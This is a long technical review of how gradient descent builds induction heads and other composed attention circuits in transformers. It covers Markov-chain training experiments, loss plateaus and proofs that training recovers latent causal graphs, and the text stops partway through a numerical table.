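# How gradient descent builds multi-layer attention circuits in transformers

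## Attention heads, induction heads and the question of how they are learned

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters, and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Attention heads, small units stacked in layers, move information between positions in the sequence. Gradient descent sets the numbers inside each head by repeatedly changing them a little in the direction that lowers the prediction error.

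Gradient descent does not explicitly assign roles to heads. Yet trained transformers contain composed circuits, in which two or more heads sit in different layers and a later head uses what an earlier one wrote. It is not obvious how small local adjustments produce this division of labour. Much of the research on this problem has focused on the induction head, the smallest well-understood case.

### What one head computes

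The model first turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector $x_t$ at position $t$ that every layer reads from and adds to. A head works on these vectors with four matrices, called query, key, value and output:

$$a_{t,j} = \frac{\exp(x_t^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j)}{\sum_{i\le t}\exp(x_t^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_i)}, \qquad x_t \leftarrow x_t + W_O W_V \sum_{j \le t} a_{t,j}\,x_j .$$

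The left half is a softmax. It scores position $t$ against each position $j$, exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, so the attention weights $a_{t,j}$ are positive and sum to one. The right half averages the vectors $x_j$ using those weights, multiplies the average by two matrices and adds the result to the residual stream. Both sums stop at $t$. This restriction, called the causal mask, prevents a model in training from copying the token it has to predict.

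The four matrices occur only in two products, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) bases its analysis on this fact. The query-key product $W_Q^\top W_K$ determines where a head takes information from, and the output-value product $W_O W_V$ determines what the head writes after attending there. After the last layer, one more matrix and a final softmax turn the vector at the last position into next-token probabilities.

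Standard transformers also have feed-forward layers, which act on each position separately and hold about two thirds of the parameters. Much of the theory omits these layers, which makes the mathematics tractable but is also the first reason for caution in applying its results to full-size models.

Attention heads add their outputs to the residual stream, so an early head's output stays available to later heads unless something cancels it. A later head can read that output through its query or key, which changes where the head attends, or through its value, which changes what it passes on. Elhage and colleagues call these Q-, K- and V-composition, and the induction head needs only K-composition.

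### The induction head, worked by hand

An induction head finds earlier occurrences of the current token and predicts whatever followed them. This takes two attention heads, and the name originally referred only to the second. Many later papers use it for the pair, which is more useful when discussing training because training has to produce both heads.

In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) describe the mechanism matrix by matrix. Suppose the context contains $a$ followed by $b$, and the current token is again $a$.

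1. In the first layer, a previous-token head uses the position vectors to attend one step back. At the position of $b$ it adds a copy of $a$'s embedding, transformed by its output-value matrices. In high dimensions the transformed copy is nearly orthogonal to the ordinary embeddings, so the position now carries both "this is $b$" and "$a$ came before" without the two blurring together.
2. In the second layer, the query at the current position comes from the plain embedding of $a$. The keys come from the transformed copies. The score is high exactly where the preceding token was $a$, which is the position of $b$.
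3. The second head then copies the token it has found, $b$, into the output, raising its probability.

For example, suppose the context is A B A C A B A and the model has to predict the eighth token.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | A | C | A | B | A |
| Written by the previous-token head | none | A | B | A | C | A | B |
| Matches the final A? | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no |

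A unigram predictor, which only counts tokens in the context, gives A probability 4/7, B 2/7 and C 1/7. The induction head averages over the three matching positions and gives B 2/3 and C 1/3. It gives A probability 0 because A has never followed A.

Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so a real head only approaches those fractions. Let a match score $\beta$ and a non-match score 0. The prediction is then

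$$P(A)=\frac{4}{3e^{\beta}+4},\qquad P(B)=\frac{2e^{\beta}}{3e^{\beta}+4},\qquad P(C)=\frac{e^{\beta}}{3e^{\beta}+4}.$$

At $\beta=5$ the three matches already receive 99% of the attention. At $\beta=0$ the formula gives 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, which are the token frequencies. So a second head that attends to everything equally is a unigram predictor, and increasing $\beta$ smoothly turns it into an induction head, provided the first head is in place.

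Bietti and colleagues compared one-layer and two-layer transformers on text whose characters mostly followed fixed statistics, except for a few trigger characters whose successors changed from one sequence to the next. With a fixed set of triggers, the two-layer transformer predicted those successors with over 99% accuracy after their first appearance, compared with about 55% for the one-layer transformer.

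### How induction heads came to light

In 2021 Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic analyzed attention-only transformers with at most two layers. The one-layer models amounted to tables of which token tends to follow which, plus rules for predicting the next token from the current token and one earlier token. The two-layer models had induction heads, a discovery that shaped later research. These heads were built by K-composition with a previous-token head. They also worked on repeated strings of random tokens, where statistics about which token follows which don't help.

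A year later Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and the loss curve had a bump at that point. They also tracked how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. That advantage rose in the same window from under 0.15 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss) to about 0.4, and then stayed there. Some predictions got worse. In a passage that mentions "Mrs Dursley" twice, the models after the change wrongly predicted "Dursley" after "Mrs" where the text first says "Mrs Potter".

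The most telling experiment in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" changed the architecture so that each head could mix a token's key with the previous token's key, which supplies what a previous-token head would otherwise have to provide. One-layer models had never shown the sudden improvement in in-context learning, but with this change they did. Removing heads from small models also gave causal evidence. The evidence for large models was mainly correlational, and the paper states that something else forming at the same time, such as a general ability to compose layers, could explain part of the effect.

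### Three tasks

Natural text mixes too many patterns for clean measurement, so most later studies train on artificial sequences.

The most common task is the in-context Markov chain. A Markov chain is a random sequence in which each token depends only on the one before it, through a table of transition probabilities. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) draw a new table for every sequence, usually over two or three tokens. The model therefore can't rely on a table memorised in its weights and has to estimate the transitions from the context. Raw fractions such as 2/3 and 1/3 are slightly overconfident after three observations. If all tables are equally likely beforehand, the best estimate of a successor's probability is $(c+1)/(N+k)$, where $c$ is the number of times that successor appeared, $N$ is the total number of observed successors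 and $k$ is the number of token types. For the sequence above, that gives B 1/2, C 1/3 and A 1/6. These estimates get closer to the raw fractions as the context grows.

*How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) introduced a wider task that includes the Markov chain as one case. In its main setting, each position $i$ has at most one parent, an earlier position $p(i)$, and the token at $i$ depends on the token at $p(i)$. The transition table changes with every sequence, but the pattern of parents, called the latent causal graph, stays fixed and hidden throughout training. If $p(i)=i-1$, the graph is a chain. If $p(2k)=2k-1$, the sequence is a list of inputs and outputs of an unknown function. The task separates two kinds of learning, since the model can store the graph in its first-layer weights but has to infer the table from the context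 each time.

In k-hop lookup, the third task, the letter found by one search becomes the letter to look for in the next. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) illustrates this with the string "baebcabebdea". The last letter is *a*. The most recent earlier *a* is followed by *b*, so one hop gives *b*. The most recent *b* before that one is followed by *c*, so two hops give *c*. A third hop fails because there is no earlier *c*. One-hop lookup uses only the latest match, so it answers B on A B A C A B A, whereas the Markov task averages over all the matches.

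*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) groups k-hop lookup and in-context n-gram prediction, which conditions on several preceding tokens instead of one, into a single class of tasks. In every task in this class, the model predicts from a list of short blocks of tokens. The resemblance is useful, but a result about one of these tasks does not necessarily hold for the others.

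### Why neither half helps alone

Theorists usually idealise training to prove results about it. They replace the loss on a finite batch of sequences with the population loss, $L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}[\ell(\theta;\text{sequence})]$, the average over the whole data distribution, which removes sampling noise. Many also take the step size $\eta$ to zero, which turns gradient descent, $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\nabla L(\theta)$, into gradient flow, the differential equation $d\theta/dt=-\nabla L(\theta)$.

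Even with both simplifications, the induction head is hard to learn, as the worked example shows. If the model has a perfect previous-token head but an untrained second layer, with $\beta=0$, the prediction is still 4/7, 2/7, 1/7. The previous-token head does not change the output, so it cannot lower the loss.

In the reverse case, the second head compares the final A with the first layer's output, but the first layer is untrained and writes the average of all tokens so far at each position. The share of A in those averages is 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2 and 4/7, which is higher at positions that hold an A than at the others. Setting $\beta=1$ therefore raises the predicted probability of A from 0.57 to 0.63 when it should fall, so the prediction on this sequence is worse than with neither layer trained.

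A faint useful signal can survive averaging over all sequences. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) studies a context of $N$ item-label pairs, where the model must return the label of a queried item. In this setting, an untrained first layer copies a little of each item to its label, with a strength of order $1/N$. The gradient that trains the second layer to match the queried item is weaker, of order $1/N^2$, so it is close to zero in a long context.

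Nichani and colleagues find the same dependence in their simplified two-layer model, where the gradient on the first layer's attention weights is proportional to $\beta_0$, the strength with which the second layer matches tokens at the start of training. If $\beta_0$ is zero, the second layer attends uniformly whatever the first layer does, so the first layer receives no gradient. Edelman and colleagues reach a similar conclusion on the Markov task, where the learning signal for the first layer depends on how much the second layer has already learned.

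Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, capture the effect in a toy model where the output is a product of separately learned parts. Reduced to single numbers, the loss is $\tfrac12(1-abc)^2$ and gradient flow gives

$$\frac{da}{dt} = (1-abc)\,bc .$$

With all three numbers at 0.1, $a$ grows at a rate of about 0.01. If $b$ and $c$ are instead fixed at their final value of 1, $a$ grows at a rate of 0.9, ninety times faster, and approaches its target in a smooth exponential curve. When all three are learned together, they grow slowly for a long time and then rise quickly.

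They then tested the idea in a small but real transformer, trained to label images from two labelled examples in the context. Their method, clamping, supplies the correct activations for chosen parts of the circuit throughout training. Clamping only the first head's attention pattern left the abrupt drop in the loss mostly unchanged. To get smooth learning, they had to isolate three parts: the previous-token head, the matching step, and the copying of the retrieved label to the output. Each learned with little or no sudden jump once the other two were in place. Earlier accounts had mostly taken the copying step for granted.

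Proofs usually get around the difficulty with stage-wise training, which trains one group of weights at a time while the others stay frozen. Nichani and colleagues train the first attention layer for a set number of steps, freeze it, and then train the second. (They use a disentangled transformer, in which heads append their outputs to the residual stream instead of adding them.) This allows a complete guarantee but fixes the order of learning in advance. That is a considerable limitation, because when Bietti and colleagues trained the layers together, they saw the model learn the later parts of the circuit first. A stage-wise proof can show that gradient descent is able to assemble the parts, but not which part ordinary training assembles first.

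### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Whether a transformer can represent a circuit depends only on its architecture. Edelman and colleagues show that two layers with one head each can represent a solution to the Markov task by writing down weights that solve it. Such a construction doesn't show that training would find those weights. Nichani and colleagues make this criticism of a line of work showing that transformers can implement algorithms such as linear regression, and Sanford and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their own work. They prove that a depth logarithmic in $k$ is enough for k-hop lookup and find that trained models learn the task, but they call a theory of how such solutions are learned an open question.

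Whether gradient descent finds the circuit is a separate question, and the answer depends on the data, the initial weights and the training procedure. A training run can show this for one setup, while a proof covers a family of setups, but usually only for a model simplified to resemble the expected solution. Nichani and colleagues, for instance, examined trained weights, saw which blocks stayed near zero, and proved their theorem for a model with those blocks fixed at zero.

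Good predictions do not establish that a trained model contains the circuit. Elhage and colleagues point out that some transformers can do induction another way, by using position vectors as pointers, and the one-layer models with blended keys show the right behaviour without a previous-token head. The usual test is ablation, which means switching heads off and measuring how much performance drops. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports such a test on artificial token sequences. With every induction head switched off, language models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model kept only a little of its accuracy. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect.

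That is good evidence that those heads produce the behaviour, but it doesn't show how they formed. A null result would be harder to interpret. In the small transformer of Singh and colleagues, accuracy was about 98% with the strongest induction head alone, and also about 98% when only that head was removed. Removing any other single head had almost no visible effect, although several of them could do much of the task on their own.

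## Training runs on Markov chains: from token counts to the induction head

Ablation tests a circuit that training has already built. To watch a circuit form, Edelman and colleagues trained very small transformers on in-context Markov chains and compared the models' predictions throughout training with those of three simple rules.

### Three rules and their losses

Each training sequence has 100 tokens, and the chains usually have two or three states (token types). Every row of the transition table is an independent draw from a flat Dirichlet distribution, which makes all possible rows equally likely. The first token is drawn from the chain's stationary distribution, the long-run share of time the chain spends in each state.

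The model has two attention layers with one head each, no feed-forward layers, and a residual stream of 16 numbers per position. It encodes position as relative distance, such as "one back" or "two back". Each training step used 64 fresh sequences, and a run took under ten minutes on one consumer graphics card.

The uniform rule gives every token the same probability, the unigram rule is the token counter from the worked example, and the bigram rule makes the same predictions as a finished induction head. Edelman and colleagues measured loss at the last position as the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the true next-token probabilities, which is how much the model's cross-entropy exceeds that of a predictor that knows the chain's table.

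The prior over chains determines how well each rule can do. For two states and a long context, the avoidable loss is about 0.21 nats for the uniform rule and about 0.08 for the unigram rule. The bigram rule would reach zero with unlimited context, but estimating the table from 100 tokens adds roughly 0.01. The unigram rule, which only counts tokens, therefore removes about three fifths of the avoidable loss without needing one layer to build on another.

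### Two drops with a plateau between them

The loss fell quickly at first, barely moved for most of the run, then fell quickly again to near the bigram rule's loss. The plateau was at the unigram rule's loss. Since two different predictors can have the same loss, Edelman and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between the model's output and each rule's output. The model's predictions started out uniform. Their divergence from the unigram rule then dropped close to zero and stayed there throughout the plateau. When the loss fell again, the predictions moved away from the unigram rule and towards the bigram rule.

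In the first version of their paper, Edelman and colleagues report that the induction head formed after around 92,000 training sequences, or about 1,440 steps. By 121,000 sequences (about 1,890 steps), both layers of a three-state model had the attention patterns of an induction head.

The order held across ten random seeds, although the length of the plateau varied. It also held with feed-forward layers and with eight states. With eight states, the unigram phase required sequences of 200 tokens, because random chains with more states spend their time more evenly across them, which makes token counts less informative. One-layer models stayed at the unigram level even with about eight times as much training, with or without feed-forward layers.

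The order depends on how many different chains the models train on. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained models on a fixed collection of ten-state chains instead of drawing a new one each time. These models also began with unigram predictions. They then went straight on to the bigram rule if the collection held more than about 94 chains, but with fewer, they memorised the chains.

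### Does the unigram solution help or hinder?

Edelman and colleagues tested whether learning to count tokens helps or hinders a model in learning to count pairs. They changed the training data so that token counts carried no information.

They used doubly stochastic chains, in which the columns of the transition table sum to one as well as the rows, so all states are equally common in the long run. For example, suppose a chain has two states, A and B, and stays where it is with probability 0.9. A and B each make up half of a long sequence, so the unigram rule does no better than guessing, but predicting that the current token will repeat is right 90% of the time. If the rows of the table are instead all identical, the current token gives no information about the next, and the unigram rule is the best available.

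One group of models trained only on doubly stochastic chains, and another trained on a mixture with 25% identical-row chains. The number of doubly stochastic sequences was the same for both groups, so the second group's identical-row sequences were extra data. All models were then tested on the original distribution.

The models trained without unigram information learned faster and had no unigram plateau. They also did well on ordinary chains, though they had trained only on a special kind. The mixed group took longer to reach a low loss, even with more data and more training steps. In a blog post, Edelman and colleagues report the same delay for four-state chains, averaged over ten seeds, though the mixed group ended at a slightly lower loss. In an earlier experiment with two-state chains, the same researchers gradually varied how useful the token counts were and found long plateaus only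 where the counts were informative.

This is good evidence that data favouring the unigram rule delays the induction head. The comparison counts only doubly stochastic sequences, so useful data arriving more slowly can't fully explain the delay. The cause is less clear. Having learned the unigram rule might interfere with learning the induction head, or the identical-row sequences might keep pulling the weights in an unhelpful direction while they remain in the training data. Removing those sequences partway through training would help to separate these explanations.

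### Why the second layer moves first

To explain the order, Edelman and colleagues analyse a stripped-down model with one set of weights per layer. The first layer is a list $v$, in which $v_j$ controls how strongly each position attends to the token $j$ places back. The second is a table $W$, in which $W_{a,b}$ is the match score between the current token $a$ and a token $b$ that the first layer has copied forward. After $T$ tokens, the score for predicting $s$ next is

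$$f_s=\sum_{i\le T}\mathbf 1[x_i=s]\sum_{j\le i} a_{i,j}\,W_{x_T,\,x_{i-j}},\qquad a_{i,j}=\frac{e^{v_j}}{\sum_{\ell\le i}e^{v_\ell}} .$$

For each position $i$ that holds $s$, the formula adds the average match score between the current token and the tokens up to $i$. If $v_1$ is very large and $W$ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, the formula gives bigram counts. If the entries of $v$ are all equal and so are the entries of $W$, it gives values proportional to unigram counts.

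Training starts with $v=0$ and $W=0$. The effect of a small change in $v_m$ is

$$\frac{\partial f_s}{\partial v_m}=\sum_{m\le i\le T}\mathbf 1[x_i=s]\;a_{i,m}\Big(W_{x_T,x_{i-m}}-\sum_{j\le i} a_{i,j}W_{x_T,x_{i-j}}\Big).$$

The bracket compares the match score $m$ places back with the average match score. When $W$ is zero or all its entries are equal, the bracket is zero and the first layer gets no gradient, as in the simplified model of Nichani and colleagues. The derivative with respect to $W$ has no such factor, so the second layer can start learning immediately.

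The first gradient step therefore changes only $W$. All its entries grow, but with two states the matching entries grow about four times as much as the others. On the second step the bracket is no longer zero, so $v$ begins to change. The leading coefficient is about 0.034 for the previous token, 0.011 for the current token and −0.002 for the token two back, so attention shifts towards the previous token. With suitable step sizes, the model ends up with a mixture of bigram and unigram counts, in a ratio of about three to one when there are two states.

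The early preference for matching comes from sequences that one token dominates. At the start, the first layer averages over everything, so $W$ can only respond to token frequencies. Unigram counts predict best in sequences with a dominant token. The current token is usually the dominant one, and so are most of the tokens in the average, so rewarding the average mostly rewards matches between them.

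This fits poorly with the data experiment. In the simplified model, sequences that suit the unigram rule supply nearly all of the gradient on the first step and so help to start the circuit, but adding such sequences slowed the transformer's learning. The theorem covers mixtures of doubly stochastic and identical-row chains, but not purely doubly stochastic data, on which the transformers learned fastest.

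In the first version of the paper, Edelman and colleagues partly answer this with a calculation for symmetric two-state chains. They find that the second layer's gradient grows more slowly with context length, but all of it falls on the matching entries. The calculation doesn't show which effect matters more over a full training run.

That first version also shows that the exact result depends heavily on the starting point. All its weights began at the same small positive value, and its first layer had no softmax. The first layer received an unhelpful gradient on the first step, which mostly favoured the current token. Combined with a nearly uniform $W$, this gives the unigram rule. So the first layer can change from the first step, but in both versions it gets a useful gradient only after the second layer has started to match tokens.

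The published theorem covers two steps with hand-chosen sizes, which is very different from training for 1,440 ordinary steps. The first step must be very small, of order $1/T^2$, and the second much larger, of order at least $T$. Edelman and colleagues see this difference as corresponding to the fast first phase and slow second phase of real training.

The analysis of the simplified model in the first version predicts that the first layer will temporarily favour looking back an odd number of tokens, although only looking back by one is useful. Edelman and colleagues found this alternating pattern in actual transformers, including a two-state model after 64,000 sequences. This is the best evidence that the simplified model captures something real, since the pattern isn't apparent from the finished circuit. They are more cautious about whether the transformer learns the second layer first,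 describing the evidence as "not so clear". The second head's attention depends on the first head's output, so its attention pattern can change a great deal even if its own weights hardly change.

### Longer dependencies

The same staircase appears when the next token depends on the previous two. Edelman and colleagues trained a model with three heads per layer on 200-token sequences, and its predictions moved from uniform to unigram to bigram to trigram, with a plateau at each intermediate rule. In their runs with $n-1$ heads in the first layer, one head attended to the previous token, another to the token two back, and so on.

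With a single head per layer, the models Edelman and colleagues trained got no further than the bigram rule. Later work by Rajaraman and colleagues, cited in the published version of the Edelman paper, found that one head per layer can be enough if training lasts long enough. A run that stops on a plateau therefore doesn't prove that the model can't learn more. This also applies to the one-layer runs, which only show that the model didn't improve within a fixed training budget.

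### What changes while the loss stands still

Plateaus also occur on tasks with no Markov chain or induction head. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, looked for features these plateaus share. In their main task, a model receives 16 random numbers and must output a copy of the first number and the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17. One attention layer with a single head, followed by a feed-forward layer, can solve it perfectly.

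During the plateau the model got the copied number right and most of the sums wrong. This partial solution plays the same role as the unigram rule. Two other things happened that the loss curve didn't show:

- **Repetition bias.** Within about 50 steps, roughly 80% of output tokens were the same as the next one.
- **Representation collapse.** The vectors at different output positions became nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means they point in exactly the same direction). The copied first position was an exception.

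Gopalani and Hu measured the share of attention that fell on the correct input positions. It rose steadily from near 0 to near 0.8 over training, with much of the rise between steps 50 and 150, when the loss was barely falling.

To test whether slow attention learning was causing the plateau, they multiplied the attention on the correct positions by ten from the start. The model converged faster, and its peak similarity fell to about 0.6. Multiplying the attention by 0.5 or 0.2 instead prolonged both the plateau and the collapse.

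They then took the embeddings and attention weights from a fully trained model, froze them, and retrained everything else from scratch. The plateau disappeared. It remained when they started with the final feed-forward layer instead, or with the final embeddings and output layer. Only the attention weights made a large difference, although supplying any part of the solution might be expected to speed up training.

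So on this task, learning where to attend is the bottleneck. The role of repetition and collapse is less certain, because the interventions that changed attention also changed them. They may be symptoms of poor attention rather than a separate obstacle. Gopalani and Hu do not establish why attention is slow to learn.

The main task uses only one attention layer, so the result needs care when applied to composed circuits. In the clamping experiments described earlier, Singh and colleagues supplied the correct attention pattern for the first of two heads and still saw an abrupt drop. The two findings are compatible because the frozen weights in the one-layer task contain all the attention the model needs, while the second head in the induction circuit still has to learn to match. A plateau alone therefore doesn't show that a composed circuit is forming.

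In Gopalani and Hu's study, the task closest to a composed circuit is rearranging a sequence into a given order. During training, the two-layer model first produced repetitive output, then the right tokens in the wrong order, and finally the correct sequence. Here too, the model learned a simple partial rule before its attention layers worked together.

### From small runs to language models

Training runs like these can show which rule comes first in a given setting, when the model switches rules, and how changing the data affects the switch, but showing that the order is unavoidable requires an argument about the loss itself. According to *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026), Varre and colleagues have characterised in-context n-gram predictors as near-stationary points of the loss, where the gradient is almost zero.

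A loss curve also doesn't show which circuit caused a drop, especially in deeper models. Musat and colleagues trained a three-layer model on in-context bigrams from 12 random seeds and had to track the strength of seven circuit components to tell which of three possible induction circuits had become dominant.

Some of the plateau behaviour appears in language models. In Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, Gopalani and Hu found that average similarity rose from 0.4–0.65 to above 0.9 within a few training steps, and many outputs repeated a single token, such as a line break. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, similarity was about 0.93 at step 150 and had fallen to 0.43 by step 600. These checks cover repetition and collapse but not the step from unigram to bigram prediction.

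Some evidence at larger scale also supports the idea of hidden progress before a sudden change. In a language model whose induction heads formed abruptly, *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) finds that the most influential training examples were spread evenly across training. The heads continued to develop even when 95% of the examples in a window around the transition were masked out, so a particular batch of data probably didn't trigger them.

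Timing is harder to carry over from Markov chains to text. Text offers many partial rules at once, and different attention patterns can emerge at very different times. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) compares induction heads with attention sinks, heads that direct much of their attention to the first token, in models with about a billion parameters. The two appeared at points in training that differed by a factor of 10 to 20 in tokens seen, and one emerged gradually while the other emerged abruptly.

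## Proofs that training recovers a hidden graph when each token has one parent

To prove that gradient descent will build a circuit, theorists need a model whose gradient they can write down and follow to the end of training. Nichani and colleagues do this for a two-layer transformer with two trainable matrices, on hidden graphs in which each position has at most one parent. Their central step is a formula for the gradient on the first attention layer. They use information theory to show that this gradient is largest at the true parent.

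### The task and the reduced model

In the latent causal graph task, each sequence has $T$ positions, an alphabet of $S$ tokens and its own transition table $\pi$. Positions without a parent, called roots, get a token drawn from the table's stationary distribution $\mu$. Every other position $i$ except the last gets a token drawn from the row of $\pi$ for the token at its parent $p(i)$. The last position gets a token drawn uniformly and independently of the rest of the sequence, and the model has to predict the token that would follow it under $\pi$.

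In the disentangled transformer, each position starts with a vector of $S$ numbers encoding its token and $T$ numbers encoding its place. Each head appends its output to the end of this vector, so the outputs of different heads are easy to tell apart. With one head per layer, the vector doubles in length at every layer. Nichani and colleagues prove that any attention-only transformer computes the same function as some disentangled transformer with the same depth and number of heads, and that the converse holds if the ordinary transformer is wide enough.

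This equivalence covers the functions the two models can represent, but not how they train. The disentangled model merges the query and key matrices into one, and gradient descent updates a single matrix differently from a product of two. Bietti and colleagues, who merge the matrices in a similar way, note that this changes the training dynamics.

The reduced model goes further and fixes nearly all the weights, leaving two blocks to train. $A^{(1)}$ has one score for each pair of positions and determines where the first layer attends. $A^{(2)}$ has one score for each pair of tokens and determines how well the last token matches whatever the first layer has copied. Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the token codes and $x_T$ the code of the last token. The prediction is

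$$f = X^\top\,\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\mathrm{softmax}(A^{(1)})\,X\,A^{(2)\top} x_T\Big),$$

where the inner softmax works row by row on positions up to the current one. It replaces each position with a weighted average of the tokens so far. The model then compares these averages with the last token, turns the scores into attention weights and adds up the weight that falls on each token. The result is already a list of probabilities. With 10 tokens and 20 positions, the full disentangled model has 5,700 trainable numbers and the reduced model has 310.

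Training starts with $A^{(1)}=0$, so every position averages evenly over itself and everything before it. $A^{(2)}$ starts as the identity matrix times a tiny constant $\beta_0$, so the second layer gives slightly more weight to matching tokens. Stage one trains only $A^{(1)}$ and stage two only $A^{(2)}$.

### Why the true parent gets the largest gradient

Suppose the last token is $s$. Write $a_{ij}$ for the first layer's attention from $i$ to $j$, and $\hat\mu(s')$ for the share of $s'$ in the context. Because $\beta_0$ is tiny, the second layer's attention is almost uniform, and the probability the model gives to $s'$ is approximately

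$$f_{s'} \approx \hat\mu(s') + \frac{\beta_0}{T}\sum_i\big(\mathbf 1[s_i=s']-\hat\mu(s')\big)\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,\mathbf 1[s_j=s].$$

The model predicts token frequencies plus a small correction. The correction raises the prediction for $s'$ if positions holding $s'$ attend more than average to positions holding $s$.

Raising $f_{s'}$ lowers the loss at a rate of $\pi(s'\mid s)/f_{s'}$, which in a long sequence is close to $\pi(s'\mid s)/\mu(s')$. Combining the two and averaging over sequences gives the direction in which gradient descent moves each score:

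$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial A^{(1)}_{ij}} \approx \frac{\beta_0}{ST}\,a_{ij}\Big(g_{ij}-\sum_k a_{ik}\,g_{ik}\Big),\qquad g_{ij}=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{s,s'}\frac{\pi(s'\mid s)}{\mu(s')}\,P(s_j=s,\,s_i=s')\Big]-1 .$$

The score for $j$ rises relative to those for other positions if $g_{ij}$ is larger than their values of $g$. To compute $g_{ij}$, we divide the probability of the token at $i$ after the token at $j$ by the overall frequency of the token at $i$, average this ratio over all sequences, and subtract one.

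If $j$ is the parent of $i$, the pair $(s,s')$ occurs with probability $\mu(s)\pi(s'\mid s)$, and the formula becomes

$$g_{i,p(i)}=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{s,s'}\frac{\mu(s)\,\pi(s'\mid s)^2}{\mu(s')}\Big]-1 .$$

This is exactly the chi-squared mutual information between the two tokens, given the table. For two variables $Y$ and $Z$, that quantity is

$$I_{\chi^2}(Y;Z)=\sum_{y,z}\frac{P(y,z)^2}{P(y)P(z)}-1 .$$

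It is zero if they are independent and grows as their joint distribution moves away from independence.

For any other earlier position, $g_{ij}$ is not itself a mutual information, but the inequality $2ab\le a^2+b^2$ bounds it by the average of two:

$$g_{ij}\le \tfrac12 I_{\chi^2}(s_i;s_{p(i)}\mid\pi)+\tfrac12 I_{\chi^2}(s_i;s_j\mid\pi).$$

The data processing inequality bounds the last term. If a variable is connected to $Z$ only through an intermediate variable, it cannot carry more information about $Z$ than the intermediate variable does. In a graph with one parent per position, every path from an earlier position $j$ to $i$ runs through $p(i)$, so the token at $j$ carries no more information about $s_i$ than the parent's token. Under the theorem's assumptions the inequality is strict, and the parent's entry is the largest by at least $\gamma^3/2S$. The constant $\gamma$ measures how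 far the tables stay from degenerate cases, and every transition must have a probability above $\gamma/S$. If $j$ and $i$ belong to separate trees, $g_{ij}$ is zero.

This argument doesn't cover $j=i$, but a position can attend to itself, and no other token is more informative about $s_i$ than $s_i$ itself. The formula then gives $g_{ii}=\mathbb E_\pi[\sum_s\pi(s\mid s)]-1$, which need not be small. The theorem avoids this by assuming that the average table is uniform, so the expected self-transition probabilities add up to one and $g_{ii}=0$.

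While the second layer stays frozen, the values $g_{ij}$ hardly change. The parent has the highest score from the first step, and the gap grows until nearly all the attention is on the parent. At a root, all the values are zero, so the attention stays uniform.

The factor $a_{ij}$ also affects speed because it starts at $1/i$, which makes the gradient weaker at late positions than at early ones. Bietti and colleagues saw the same order on their task, where the previous-token head formed much sooner for the first 64 positions than for later ones. But they suggest this happens because trigger characters usually first appear early in the text, and attending to that first appearance is enough.

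### The link to the Chow-Liu algorithm

In 1968 Chow and Liu published a method for fitting a tree to data. It computes the mutual information between every pair of variables and keeps the tree with the largest total. If the order of the variables is known, the method simply makes each variable's parent the earlier variable with which it shares the most information. Nichani and colleagues show that stage one picks the same parents, although the model isn't programmed to compute mutual information.

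The information has to be conditional on the table. Counting pairs across all the training sequences could miss the graph completely, because a pair that is common under one table may be rare under another. The gradient avoids this because its weight $\pi(s'\mid s)$ comes from the prediction target of the same sequence.

Chow-Liu works with many measures of information, and the chi-squared version appears here because of the logarithm in the loss. *Transformers Provably Learn Directed Acyclic Graphs via Kernel-Guided Mutual Information* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) later extended the idea to several parents by training a single attention layer directly on an information measure instead of next-token loss. Its findings suggest that chi-squared may not be the most effective choice.

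### A numerical illustration

Consider a hypothetical chain with two tokens that repeats the current token with probability 0.9. Both tokens are equally common, and the transition table's second eigenvalue is $0.9-0.1=0.8$, so a token's influence is multiplied by 0.8 at each step.

The ratio $\pi(s'\mid s)/\mu(s')$ is 1.8 if the two tokens are the same and 0.2 if they differ. Neighbours are the same with probability 0.9, so the parent's entry is $0.9\times1.8+0.1\times0.2-1=0.64$. Tokens two steps apart are the same with probability 0.82, which gives an entry of 0.512. In general, the entry at lag $k$ is $0.8^{k+1}$, while the mutual information is $0.8^{2k}$.

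We can add a second table that repeats the current token with probability only 0.1, so its eigenvalue is −0.8. If half the sequences use each table, the average table is uniform, as the theorem requires.

| Position attended to | Repeating chain | Switching chain | Equal mix | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itself | 0.80 | −0.80 | 0 | 1 |
| One back (the parent) | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
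| Two back | 0.512 | −0.512 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Three back | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.26 |

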